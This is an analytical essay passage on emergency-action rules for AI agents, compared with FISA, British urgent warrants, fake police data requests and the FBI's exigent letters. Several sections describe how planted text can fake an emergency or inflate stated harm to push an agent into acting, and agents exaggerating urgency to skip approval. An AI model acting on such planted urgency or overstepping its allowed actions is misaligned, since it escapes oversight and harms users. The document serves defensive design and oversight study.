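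Probably no level of confidence should allow an agent to wipe the server without prior approval. A badly mistaken agent can still be 99% sure it is right, which would clear almost any threshold. Samani and Atkeson similarly argue that preventing errors that matter even when rare takes an independently verified mechanism, because estimates of a model's reliability can only keep the risk within a bound.

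### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, which can guide an agent when no written rule covers a case. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action.

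KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec says models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) describes agents that fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) also wanted the model to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate.

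These principles favour isolating the server over wiping it, but a suspected leak with nobody answering the phone is still a difficult case, because whether to touch the server at all is debatable. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

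Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude deals more directly with absent supervisors. Anthropic wants Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, since that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also acknowledges that waiting can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to ask someone a question, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. Claude should not take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. An agent that can't reach the engineer would have to consider what she would say, which is easier if the company has given it instructions in advance.

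Anthropic also prefers Claude to report that it can't complete a task rather than get around a safeguard. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, takes the same position. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

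This limits what the formula can justify. Suppose the company has forbidden its agent to disconnect servers, and the formula puts the cost of waiting at 60,000 and the cost of acting at 10,000. Under Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules, the agent should still leave the server connected and keep trying to wake someone. Anthropic acknowledges that a model which never defies its overseers will sometimes hold back when defiance would have been better. It accepts this because nobody can yet verify whether a model's judgment deserves that much trust. The company therefore has to grant any emergency exception, and the agent shouldn't infer one from the size of the stakes.

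These documents all describe aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick notes, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training at the time of publication.

### Faking an emergency

Any exception for urgent cases also gives outsiders a reason to fake urgency. Technology companies have had this problem with requests for user data. Police in the United States normally need a subpoena, warrant or court order to get this data, but federal law lets a company hand it over without one if the company believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. To ask for data this way, police send an emergency data request, often by email.

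Criminals break into US and foreign government email accounts, including police accounts, and use them to send companies fake emergency requests for user data. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies about the practice and said that posts about it on criminal forums had risen that August. Some of the fake requests cited human trafficking or a threat to someone's life. They don't always succeed, and PayPal refused one described in the warning that claimed to be part of a child-trafficking investigation.

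Fake emergency requests have worked on very large companies, though. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police in 2021. Transparency reports suggest that both companies usually comply with emergency requests. Apple provided data in response to 93% of the 1,162 it received in the second half of 2020. Meta provided at least some data for 77% of about 21,700 in the first half of 2021.

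Those rates include many genuine requests, so they don't show how often a fake succeeds. In 2024, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that Kodex, a firm that screens requests for technology companies, had handled 1,597 emergency requests over about a year, and that 485 of them, or 30%, failed a second round of verification. Some of those may have come from real officers who filled in a form badly.

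The formula shows why companies give in. If the request is genuine, someone could die if the company refuses, so H is very large. Most requests come from the police, so p is fairly high. Nobody can retrieve a home address once a stalker has it, so r is zero, but D is still smaller than a death and falls on someone other than the company. A forger therefore needs only a convincing sender address and a frightening story. Honest officials can also stretch what counts as urgent, as they did with surveillance requests in Britain.

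AI agents are exposed to the same trick because they read emails, web pages and support tickets that strangers can write. OpenAI's 2025 Spec lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways a third party can mislead a model. If an agent has permission to act in emergencies, planted text can make it act without giving an order, just by persuading it that an emergency is happening.

Text that exaggerates the harm is particularly dangerous. Suppose the agent thinks a message has only a 1% chance of being true, but the message describes a loss of 10 million. Then pH is 100,000 and the cost of a mistaken isolation is still about 25,000, so under the formula even a sceptical agent should act. Anyone who can dictate H can control the decision, so the company should fix H in advance for each kind of incident and never take it from the message that reports the incident.

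Attackers can also lower p by staging false alarms. Suppose 60 of every 100 alarms about leaking data are real. If outsiders learn about the exception and stage another 200, only 60 in 300 are real. That is 20%, the point at which isolating the server stops being worthwhile. A threshold that was right when the company set it can become wrong because people found out about it.

The main defence is to confirm the emergency through a channel the sender doesn't control. A technology company can call the police department on a number it already has. An agent can check the network traffic itself instead of relying on an email about it. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency, and often to treat them as grounds for reporting a concern. Limiting the agent to holding actions also helps, because an attacker who fools it can cause an outage but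 can't get data. Sometimes an outage is what the attacker wants, so the company should also limit how many servers the agent can isolate in one night before it has to wake someone.

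## How emergency surveillance powers work and how often they are used

US law has let officials act first and seek approval later since at least 1968, when Congress allowed police to start some wiretaps before a judge had approved them. Ten years later, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gave officials a similar power over suspected spies and terrorists. Normally, they must first get approval from a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side. The judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds in the evidence, to believe that the target is a foreign power or works for one. FISA counts terrorist groups as foreign powers.

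### FISA's emergency rule, step by step

The current emergency rule is subsection (e) of section 1805 of the U.S. Code, *Issuance of order*. Only the attorney general, who heads the Justice Department, can authorise emergency surveillance, but FISA defines "attorney general" to include an acting attorney general, the deputy attorney general and, if the attorney general designates them, the assistant attorney general for national security. An FBI agent who wants to listen to a phone tonight therefore has to convince one of these few senior officials.

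That person must reasonably determine that the surveillance has to begin before anyone could get a court order "with due diligence". They must also determine that the facts would justify an ordinary order, including probable cause about the target and about each phone line or place. A judge sees the evidence later than usual, but officials need just as much of it. This is stricter than the formula for the leaking server, which lets the agent act on weaker evidence when waiting would do more harm. FISA requires probable cause however serious the suspected attack would be.

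In another way, the test is looser, because nobody has to show that waiting would do serious harm. The only emergency required is that the court would be too slow, so the longer an ordinary application takes to prepare, the more cases qualify.

When the attorney general authorises emergency surveillance, someone must also tell a judge of the court. The judge doesn't give permission at this point, but because an outsider now knows that surveillance has started, officials can't quietly forget a case that turns out badly.

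A full application must follow as soon as practicable, and within seven days. According to the 2021 edition of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, an official must swear to the application, set out the facts behind the suspicion and list earlier applications involving the same people or places. A senior official must certify that normal investigative techniques couldn't reasonably obtain the information. In 2024, Congress added a requirement that applications include a certification that they are accurate and complete, along with any facts known to the applicant that might count in the target's favour, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

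Without a court order, the surveillance must stop when officials have the information they wanted, when the court refuses, or seven days after the authorisation, whichever comes first. The seven days include the time the judge takes to rule, so if officials apply on the last afternoon and the judge hasn't ruled by the deadline, they have to stop the surveillance.

If the court refuses, nobody can use the information, or any evidence derived from it, in a trial, hearing or other official proceeding. Federal officials also can't use or disclose information about "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, in any other way without their consent, unless the attorney general approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. The same limits apply if the surveillance ends and no court order follows for any other reason, so the government can't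 avoid them by stopping on day six and never applying. The judge must also notify any US person named in a failed application, although the government can ask the court to waive this.

The rule has some gaps. The wider ban doesn't protect foreigners, so an agency can apparently keep using what it learned about them as intelligence. The subsection doesn't order anyone to delete the recordings. One official, the attorney general, authorises the surveillance, decides on the exception for threats to life, and assesses whether officials have complied with the ban. A company that copied this arrangement would have one manager approve an agent's emergency action, decide which data to keep if the action was later rejected, and check that everyone had complied.

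Since 2015, FISA has also had a narrower emergency rule for foreigners whom an agency was lawfully monitoring abroad and who then turn up in the United States. The agency head can continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours, but only if a gap would pose a threat of death or serious injury. The agency head must promptly notify the attorney general and, if more time is warranted, request an ordinary emergency authorisation. Without that authorisation and a later court order, the agency can keep what it collected only if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the attorney general approves.

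So a less senior official gets less time, faces a stricter test and has to give up more afterwards. A company could grade permissions the same way. It might let an agent isolate a server for an hour on its own authority, and let the on-call engineer extend the isolation until morning.

### From one day to seven

The 1978 Act gave the attorney general 24 hours to apply. Congress extended this to 72 hours in December 2001 and to the current seven days in July 2008.

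A longer deadline gives officials more time to write a careful application and a judge more time to read it. But officials who target the wrong person can now listen for a week, instead of a day, before anyone independent has to rule.

Extra time for the application also doesn't help officials start sooner, because the attorney general has to make both findings before surveillance begins. In January 2006, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales complained that lawyers at the National Security Agency (NSA), then lawyers at the Justice Department, and finally he had to be satisfied before emergency surveillance could start. He was defending a programme under which the NSA had, since 2001, monitored some international calls and emails of people in the United States without going to the court. Critics replied that the emergency rule, which the government had bypassed, already covered urgent cases.

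An agent's operator could be tempted to do the same. If the emergency procedure needs three sign-offs at 2 a.m., someone may give the agent a standing permission so that it never has to use the procedure.

### Four rules compared

The American rule for criminal wiretaps is stricter about what counts as an emergency. Besides a lack of time, it requires an immediate danger of death or serious injury, a conspiracy that threatens national security, or a conspiracy typical of organised crime. An officer specially designated by a senior Justice Department official or a state's chief prosecutor can then start listening, but must apply to a judge within 48 hours.

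In Britain, a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must normally approve a minister's interception warrant before it takes effect. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 24* (2016), the minister can skip that approval if they consider the need urgent, but must inform a commissioner. Under the government's code of practice, a warrant can be urgent because of an imminent threat to life or of serious harm or, even if nobody is in danger, because of a short-lived chance to gather intelligence or advance an investigation.

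The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this kind for live facial recognition. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans police from using the technology in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but Article 5(3) lets police start without approval in a "duly justified situation of urgency" as long as they request it within 24 hours.

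| | FISA | US criminal wiretaps | Britain | EU live facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start | Attorney general or a top deputy | Specially designated officer | Whoever issues the warrant, normally a minister | Police, where national law allows |
| What makes it urgent | No time to get an order | No time to get an order, plus one of the listed dangers | The issuer considers the need urgent | "Duly justified" urgency |
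| Deadline for asking | 7 days | 48 hours | No fixed number of hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for a ruling | Surveillance stops after 7 days without one | None | End of the third working day | None in the Act itself |
| Material after a refusal | Barred from proceedings, with wider limits for US persons | Treated as illegally obtained | Commissioner can order destruction or set conditions | Police must delete it at once |

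The short deadlines for American wiretaps and European facial recognition are less protective than they look, because they limit the time for requesting approval but not the time for ruling on the request. If police request approval within 24 hours and the court takes a week, Article 5(3) doesn't require them to stop using facial recognition while they wait. An emergency rule for AI agents needs a deadline for the ruling as well, or an action can stand indefinitely while the request is pending.

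In Britain, the deadline falls on the reviewer, the commissioner, who has to decide by the end of the third working day after the minister issues the warrant. For a warrant issued on a Friday, that means Wednesday, and over Easter it can take a full week. Under another section, an urgent warrant lapses after the fifth working day unless it is renewed, so, as with FISA's seven-day limit, the surveillance can't simply continue if nobody rules.

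The four laws also differ in how they treat a refusal. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 25* (2016), officials must do what they reasonably can to stop as soon as possible. The commissioner can then order them to destroy the material, or let them keep some of it under conditions. Before deciding, the commissioner can hear from the people who issued and carried out the warrant, but the section gives no such role to the person under surveillance, who probably doesn't know about the surveillance. The person who issued the warrant can also ask the head commissioner to reconsider the decision about the material.

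If a judge refuses to approve a minister's urgent warrant, the earlier surveillance remains lawful. Section 25 protects anything officials did before the warrant ended, and anything they couldn't reasonably stop afterwards. This makes officials less afraid to act in a real emergency, but it also reduces the consequences of wrongly declaring urgency. American criminal law instead treats the recordings as if police had broken the wiretap law from the start.

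The British approach works well when an agent had reasonable grounds for acting, because punishing its operator for an honest mistake would encourage the operator to hide the next one. It works much less well when the agent exaggerated the danger. A company could treat the two cases differently, but its reviewers would then have to judge separately whether the agent was right and whether it was honest.

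### American use after 2001

American officials rarely used the FISA emergency power in its first two decades, but they used it much more after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2003, Attorney General John Ashcroft told senators that he had authorised more than 170 emergency searches since the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*. Other attorneys general had authorised 47 in the previous 20 years.

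The period covered by the 170 emergency applications is slightly uncertain. *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General John Ashcroft* (Ashcroft, 2003) lists over 1,000 applications to the court in 2002, "including 170 emergency FISAs". If all 170 fell in 2002, the yearly rate was about 70 times the earlier one, and if they were spread over the 18 months after the attacks, it was about 50 times. On Ashcroft's figures for 2002, up to a sixth of applications began as emergencies.

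Much of this increase was probably a response to a real threat. However, Congress also tripled the deadline less than four months after the attacks, which made the emergency route easier to use just as demand for it rose. Nobody can tell from the totals how much each contributed. The totals also omit some of what officials did without prior approval in those years, since the NSA programme bypassed the court and the FBI collected phone records with exigent letters.

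James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the newspaper that "the bare numbers cry out for further scrutiny". Since 2006, the law has required the attorney general to tell committees of Congress how many emergency authorisations there were and how many the court later approved or refused. ODNI's public annual figures show that the court issued 278 orders covering about 606 targets in 2025, down from 352 orders and 759 targets in 2023. They still don't include the emergency counts, which would best show whether attorneys general use the power carefully.

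The court's record on all applications is a poor substitute for figures on emergency ones. From 1979 to 2012 it refused 11 out of nearly 34,000 applications. It still refuses one occasionally, as in January 2025, when it turned down an FBI request because the government hadn't shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or lines it wanted to monitor. That case concerned a classified technique and raised a new legal question, so it is weak evidence of how the court treats a typical emergency.

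### British use in 2024

Britain publishes more. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which approves and inspects covert surveillance, breaks down its figures for several powers by urgency in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

| Power | Authorisations | Urgent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment interference (for example, hacking a phone or computer) | 3,028 | 565 | 18.7% |
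| Interception of calls and messages | 3,058 | 264 | 8.6% |
| Covertly watching someone, usually in public | 5,814 | 499 | 8.6% |
| Covert surveillance inside homes and private vehicles, by law enforcement | 203 | 9 | 4.4% |
| Informants, by law enforcement | 1,187 | 7 | 0.6% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable because the procedures differ. For example, police don't need a commissioner's approval to watch someone in public, even when there is plenty of time to get it. Interception and equipment interference have closely matching rules for urgent cases, and together they account for 829 urgent warrants, or more than two a day.

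IPCO doesn't explain why urgency is twice as common for equipment interference as for interception. One possible reason is that a chance to get into a particular phone may pass quickly, whereas a phone tap can often wait a day. Urgency is least common for long-term informants, because recruiting them takes time. If that explanation is right, the share of urgent cases depends heavily on the type of action, and a company should expect the same of its agents' actions. For example, an emergency share of 20% might be reasonable for isolating servers but alarming for deleting files.

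Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024. Eight were for equipment interference, one was for interception, one was for a large dataset of personal information, and three were to retain confidential lawyer-client material. IPCO doesn't publish how many of the 13 were urgent, but even if all of them were, commissioners would have refused only about 1.4% of urgent equipment interference cases and about 0.4% of urgent interception cases.

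### When people grade their own urgency

Britain also has figures on what happens when people can call a request urgent with little consequence to themselves. Police often ask phone and internet companies for communications data, which records who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. IPCO staff must normally approve these requests beforehand. The applicant chooses a priority grade, which sets IPCO's target response time. The target is six working hours for Priority 2, the highest grade that reaches its authorisations team, the end of the next working day for Priority 3, and the end of the sixth working day for Priority 4.

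A Priority 2 request still needs prior approval, so an applicant who exaggerates the urgency gains only a faster answer. Yet the share of requests graded Priority 2 more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25%. During inspections, IPCO found that some public authorities were misusing the grades, sometimes in breach of the official code of practice. The increase in Priority 2 requests also delayed routine ones, which gives later applicants a reason to ask for Priority 2 too.

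IPCO then worked with police leaders and the authorities concerned to bring the numbers down. Its monthly figures show where the requests went:

| Share of authorisations | April 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority 2 (six working hours) | 25.1% | 17.7% |
| Priority 3 (next working day) | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Priority 4 (sixth working day) | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| Total number | 24,996 | 26,302 |

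Authorisations at Priority 2 fell from about 6,270 a month to about 4,660, even though the total rose. The next-day category grew by most of the difference, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the cases marked urgent in April could have waited a day. But some applicants may have overcorrected, and IPCO doesn't report whether any slower answer harmed an investigation. Crimes also vary from month to month, but Priority 2's share of the total fell steadily from July to November, which fits a change in behaviour better than chance.

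This is fairly worrying for agents, because trained officials exaggerated to save a day even though they knew that IPCO inspected them. An agent under an emergency rule would gain more, since calling a case urgent would let it act without any approval. The later decline is more encouraging. IPCO tracked the share, noticed it rising and challenged the people responsible, without having to abolish the grade or catch every misuse. A company can monitor its agents in the same way, by comparing how often each one declares an emergency and asking about any whose share starts to rise.

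### Why reviewers rarely refuse

A low refusal rate could mean that officials ask only when they have a good case, that reviewers get weak applications corrected before deciding, or that reviewers approve nearly anything. The rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

If reviewers never refuse a good application, the refusal rate is the share of applications that deserve refusal multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch. British commissioners refused 8 of the 3,036 equipment interference warrants they considered, or 0.26%. If they caught 90% of bad applications, there were about nine bad ones and they approved one. The published rate is the same if they caught only 5%, but in that case there were 160 bad ones and they approved 152.

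#### Careful selection

Decent evidence suggests that weak cases drop out early. Gonzales said that FISA emergency requests went through several layers of lawyers before reaching him, and in Britain a minister must decide on an interception warrant before a commissioner sees it. Officials also know that they couldn't use the surveillance if approval were later refused, so they have a reason to leave doubtful cases for the ordinary procedure. Research on police searches bears more directly on whether losing the evidence actually deters people.

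But internal checks can fail badly. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. All four had passed checks at the FBI and the department, and the court approved them. The inspector general then sampled other FISA applications and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 whose supporting files he could examine, although many of those mistakes were minor. Officials had more time to prepare these ordinary applications than they would have in an emergency.

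#### Revision before a decision

Reviewers often ask for changes when they could reject an application. In 2024, IPCO staff made 320,539 decisions on communications data. They rejected only 65 applications but sent back 29,129 (9%) for more work, most often because the applicant hadn't shown that the data was necessary. Counting only rejections would miss more than 99% of the cases in which reviewers did not accept an application as it stood.

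The FISA court works similarly. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters it handled over three months. According to ODNI, in February 2025 the court refused a new type of certification for collecting intelligence on the drug trade, and in April it approved an amended version. The refusal appears in the statistics, although the amended version gave the government most of what it wanted.

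Britain's judicial commissioners ask for changes much less often. In 2024 they sought clarification in 93 of the roughly 7,200 cases they could have refused, or 1.3%, compared with 9% for communications data. They later approved most of those 93. Warrants may be better prepared when they reach the commissioners, since more senior people have already worked on them.

Revision is a good explanation for rare refusals when approval comes first, because the reviewer can fix problems before anybody acts. It is less reassuring in an emergency, when officials have already acted. If a commissioner returns an application after two days of listening, officials can improve their justification, perhaps using what they heard, but they can't improve the original decision. The reviewer of an agent's emergency action therefore needs an audit log that neither the agent nor its operator can revise.

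#### Weak review

The most detailed evidence on how carefully judges read applications comes from ordinary warrants. Police in Utah apply for many search warrants through an electronic system, which records when a judge opens an application and when they decide on it. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these records to study tens of thousands of reviews.

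Judges approved over 93% of warrant applications the first time and over 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a judge could read about 700 words in three minutes and less than a page in one.

Judges approved 93% of applications straight away and 98% eventually, so roughly five of every seven that failed at first succeeded later. Revision therefore matters in Utah too, but it can't explain the initial 93%.

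A judge can approve a warrant quickly without being careless. Police use electronic warrants for routine requests, such as a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver. Much of the text is standard wording, and a judge who has seen hundreds of these requests knows which lines to read. No one can tell from the records how many of the quick approvals were wrong. Still, three minutes gives a judge little time to question the facts, and no one else is there to question them because police apply without the suspect present.

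Utah's judges decide before police act, so they can prevent a bad search. In an emergency, the judge rules when the surveillance is already running, and may be more reluctant to refuse approval, especially if it has turned up something useful. But emergency cases are fewer and more serious, so a judge might spend longer on each. The Utah study doesn't show which effect is stronger.

Weak review probably explains part of the record, at least for high-volume warrants. It explains less about the FISA court, which demanded changes in about a quarter of cases. The Carter Page applications point to a different weakness, which is that even a judge who reads every line can miss a fact the applicant left out. An agent's reviewer has the same problem if the agent writes the only account of the emergency.

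Companies can learn more about their own reviewers than the public can about judges. They could repeat Anthropic's test of planted commands, using invented emergencies that don't justify the agent's action. The share of these that reviewers reject gives an estimate of k. Suppose reviewers reject 2% of real emergency actions. If they catch 90% of the planted ones, about 2.2% of the real actions were unjustified, including 0.2% that reviewers missed. If they catch 10%, about 20% were unjustified, including 18% that reviewers missed.

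## How the FBI's exigent letters replaced legal process

Between 2003 and 2006, one FBI unit regularly obtained telephone records by sending phone companies exigent letters, short form letters that claimed an emergency and promised that legal approval would follow. Often nobody then sought the approval, so reviewers had no chance to refuse it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) draws on thousands of documents and interviews with more than 100 current and former FBI employees.

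### What the law allowed

Federal law bars phone companies from knowingly giving customers' records to the government, with some exceptions. The FBI wanted records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. In terrorism and espionage cases, it could demand these records with a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval. A senior official must certify in writing that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation. If the investigation concerns an American, it can't rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech.

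The FBI's own procedure required an agent to get approval from a supervisor, an assistant head of the field office, the office's lawyer and finally the head of the office, who signed. Until June 2007, the lawyer's review was recommended but not required. No judge was involved, so these approvals were most of the protection.

In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, a phone company could choose to hand over records, under the provision that criminals now exploit with fake police emails. For most of this period, the danger had to be immediate. The FBI didn't need legal approval afterwards, and its guidance from August 2005 even told agents not to follow such a disclosure with a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence.

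So the FBI needed either prior approval or a company's belief that someone was in danger. Unlike FISA's emergency provision, this law had no procedure for acting first and getting approval later, but the FBI invented one with its exigent letters.

### How a placeholder became routine

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI's New York office brought in an analyst from a phone company identified only as Company A because its name is classified. He could search the company's records from a desk in the office. At first he searched them only after receiving a grand jury subpoena, which agents could get quickly because several prosecutors worked in the same offices. The prosecutors later moved out, and from November 2002 agents gave him exigent letters instead. The agent who signed the earliest letter called them "placeholders", and at this stage subpoenas did follow the letters.

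Several New York agents then helped set up the Communications Analysis Unit at FBI headquarters, and a Company A analyst moved there too. The unit analysed phone records for investigators elsewhere in the FBI. It couldn't open investigations or sign national security letters, so it depended on other people to get legal approval for the records it collected.

The unit issued its first exigent letter in March 2003 and its last in November 2006. Investigators found 722 of them: 70 from 2003, 323 from 2004, 294 from 2005 and 35 from 2006. The letters covered more than 2,000 different telephone numbers, according to *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (Fine, 2010). The FBI as a whole probably issued more letters than investigators found. One New York agent thought he had signed at least 50 or 60, but investigators could find only 19.

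All but 17 of the 722 letters used the same two sentences to request records "due to exigent circumstances" and state that subpoenas "have been submitted to the U.S. Attorney's Office" (the local federal prosecutors). Fine told Congress that in most cases nobody had sought a subpoena, and that many letters were sent when there was no emergency. The standard wording gave no details of the emergency, so a reader could not check the claim.

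Three supervisory agents signed nearly half of the letters. One of them, who signed 139, said phone company employees often gave him a letter to sign after he already had the records. Another thought the statement about subpoenas "did not make sense", but signed because he feared "something would blow up in the U.S." if he didn't respond aggressively. Agents disagreed about what "exigent" meant. Some took it to mean a danger to life, and others an important case or a demand from a senior official. Glenn Rogers, the unit's chief until November 2004, said it meant events were moving fast and needed immediate attention.

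Investigators couldn't determine who had approved the template. Rogers said the Company A analyst had told him that lawyers approved it in New York, but he never asked a lawyer himself. Three agents told investigators they had raised concerns about the letters with Rogers. Two said he assured them that lawyers had approved the letters, and the third said Rogers told him not to change "a single word". Rogers didn't recall agents raising concerns about the wording. Phone company employees trusted the FBI, and a Company A analyst said "it wasn't my place to police the police". Each side took the other's acceptance of the letters as evidence that somebody had checked them.

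### Phone company staff in the FBI's office

From April 2003 to January 2008, employees of up to three phone companies worked in the unit's open-plan office. They had FBI email accounts, attended unit meetings and went to happy hours with the agents. They were supposed to be the main safeguard in an emergency, because the law depended on the company's own belief that somebody was in danger. But they often knew nothing about the case, and the Company B employee received details less than a quarter of the time. Some company employees drafted the letters for agents to sign, and one made a desktop shortcut to produce them faster.

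The Company B employee refused a letter on his second day, in September 2004, and asked for a national security letter. After an agent explained the practice, he checked with his supervisor, who told him to accept exigent letters but make sure that legal process followed. In October 2006, Company B's lawyers told him to stamp each letter with the legal definition of an emergency and to release nothing until someone at the FBI had initialled it. The stamp appears on 13 letters from the next four weeks, so the practice continued, but someone at the FBI now had to vouch for a specific claim about danger.

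Inside the FBI, requests faced even fewer checks. Agents didn't need a supervisor or lawyer to review an exigent letter. They didn't have to explain why they needed the records, name an investigation or keep a copy. Investigators interviewed 29 FBI employees from the unit, and 27 had little or no earlier experience with national security letters.

### Requests without a letter

Some staff requested records without first providing a letter. They asked by email, by telephone, in person and on sticky notes for records on at least 3,500 numbers, although a letter sometimes followed. In early 2006, an analyst wrote that the unit was working with hundreds of numbers and it wasn't practical to provide a letter for each one.

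They also asked for "sneak peeks", in which a company employee looked up a number and described the records or let an agent see the screen. The Company C employee estimated that he had handled about 300 of these, nearly half of the unit's requests to him. A senior counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". Rogers saw no legal problem because he thought the numbers belonged to the phone companies. But in 2008, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the law generally barred a company from even telling the FBI whether it served a particular customer.

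Because access was easy, the FBI also collected more than it needed. Only 77 of the 722 exigent letters specified a range of dates. The unit loaded the records into a database without comparing them with the request, so it could not reliably notice when a company had sent more than the FBI had requested.

### The backlog

The unit had promised legal process that other people had to produce, and those people had little reason to hurry because they already had the records they wanted. By January 2005, two of the companies were still waiting for legal process on 188 numbers, about two-thirds of those the unit had asked them about in 2004. The unit obtained it for about 25% of the Company B requests pending between January and September 2005, and for about 30% of those pending from then until April 2006. Some investigations closed before anyone obtained it.

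The unit kept no list of the documents it had promised and relied on the companies to remind it. In February 2005 it introduced a database to track each request, the promised document and when that document arrived, but staff found the database cumbersome. Bassem Youssef, who had replaced Rogers as chief, told investigators that only its designer wanted to use it and that it "died instantly".

FBI lawyers learned of the letters in December 2004 but didn't stop them. In April 2005, one lawyer advised the unit that it could use a letter if the requester "cannot await an NSL" (a national security letter), a much weaker test than a danger to life. She knew the law didn't specifically provide for later approval, but believed its purpose allowed it in real emergencies if approval followed within a day or two. She also proposed opening general investigations into common kinds of threat, so that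 every urgent request would fall under one. The FBI never opened them, and doing so might have made the requirement for an investigation meaningless.

The same lawyer wanted one of the late national security letters to disclose that the FBI already had the records. Her superior, Julie Thomas, signed seven such letters in the first half of 2005, and none disclosed it. Thomas later said that the letters misled nobody because the companies knew they had already supplied the records.

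The number of exigent letters fell after the April advice. It fell again after a meeting that September, when other units agreed to provide national security letters in advance except in extreme cases. But informal requests continued, so the falling count made the problem look smaller than it was. Britain's falling share of Priority 2 requests is better evidence because applicants who didn't use that grade had to choose another one that IPCO also counted. A company that counts its agents' declared emergencies also needs to know whether the agents are taking the same actions without declaring an emergency.

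### The blanket letters

Between May and October 2006, four counterterrorism officials signed 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records that the FBI had already received. One listed 700 numbers, and the FBI could find exigent letters for only 235 of them. The last eight together covered more than 1,500 numbers.

The attempt failed legally because the law doesn't allow the FBI to approve a request retroactively. Fine also found that the first three letters covered many numbers with no relevance to a national security investigation, and that all 11 lacked supporting documents. The FBI didn't disclose in any of them that it already had the records, some for more than three years. Anyone who later found a blanket letter in the files would have seen what looked like a new request signed by a senior official, so the problem would have been harder to notice than a missing approval.

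### Where the records went

Investigators checked 37 applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that mentioned phone numbers linked to exigent letters or informal requests. They found five false statements in four sworn FBI declarations. The statements generally said the FBI had obtained information through a national security letter or subpoena when it had used an exigent letter or another informal request. In one case, the national security letter was dated more than two months after the court's order.

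The Justice Department told the court about the errors but considered them immaterial. It argued that the information about the phones was correct and that breaking this particular law doesn't make evidence inadmissible. The department's Inspector General agreed that the errors were immaterial under the court's rules, but considered any inaccurate statement to the court serious and expected other applications to contain similar ones. The FBI could therefore use improperly obtained records to seek further surveillance without penalty.

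The unit also misused an exigent letter in a leak investigation. An FBI agent asked the unit whether phone companies would have records of certain calls by reporters at the Washington Post and the New York Times. He and a prosecutor were discussing whether to seek the attorney general's approval, which Justice Department rules required before they could subpoena the records. A supervisory agent in the unit sent Company A an exigent letter anyway, and later couldn't recall why.

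Company A supplied records of 1,627 calls, only three of which were made during the seven months that interested the agent. The unit put all of them in a database and emailed them to him. He said he never opened the attachments. The records stayed in the database for more than three years, until the inspector general's investigators discovered them in 2008. The FBI then deleted them and informed both newspapers.

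The agent had asked a question and his colleague treated it as an instruction. Anthropic's auto mode classifier sometimes made a similar mistake.

The FBI can no longer identify some of the records it obtained improperly. At least 52 exigent letters asked Company A for a "community of interest", which could bring in records for numbers the FBI hadn't listed. The unit put these records in the same database as the others without labeling them. Tracing data to its source depends on such labels, so in 2010 the FBI couldn't identify with certainty which records had come from the wider requests.

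### The FBI's defence

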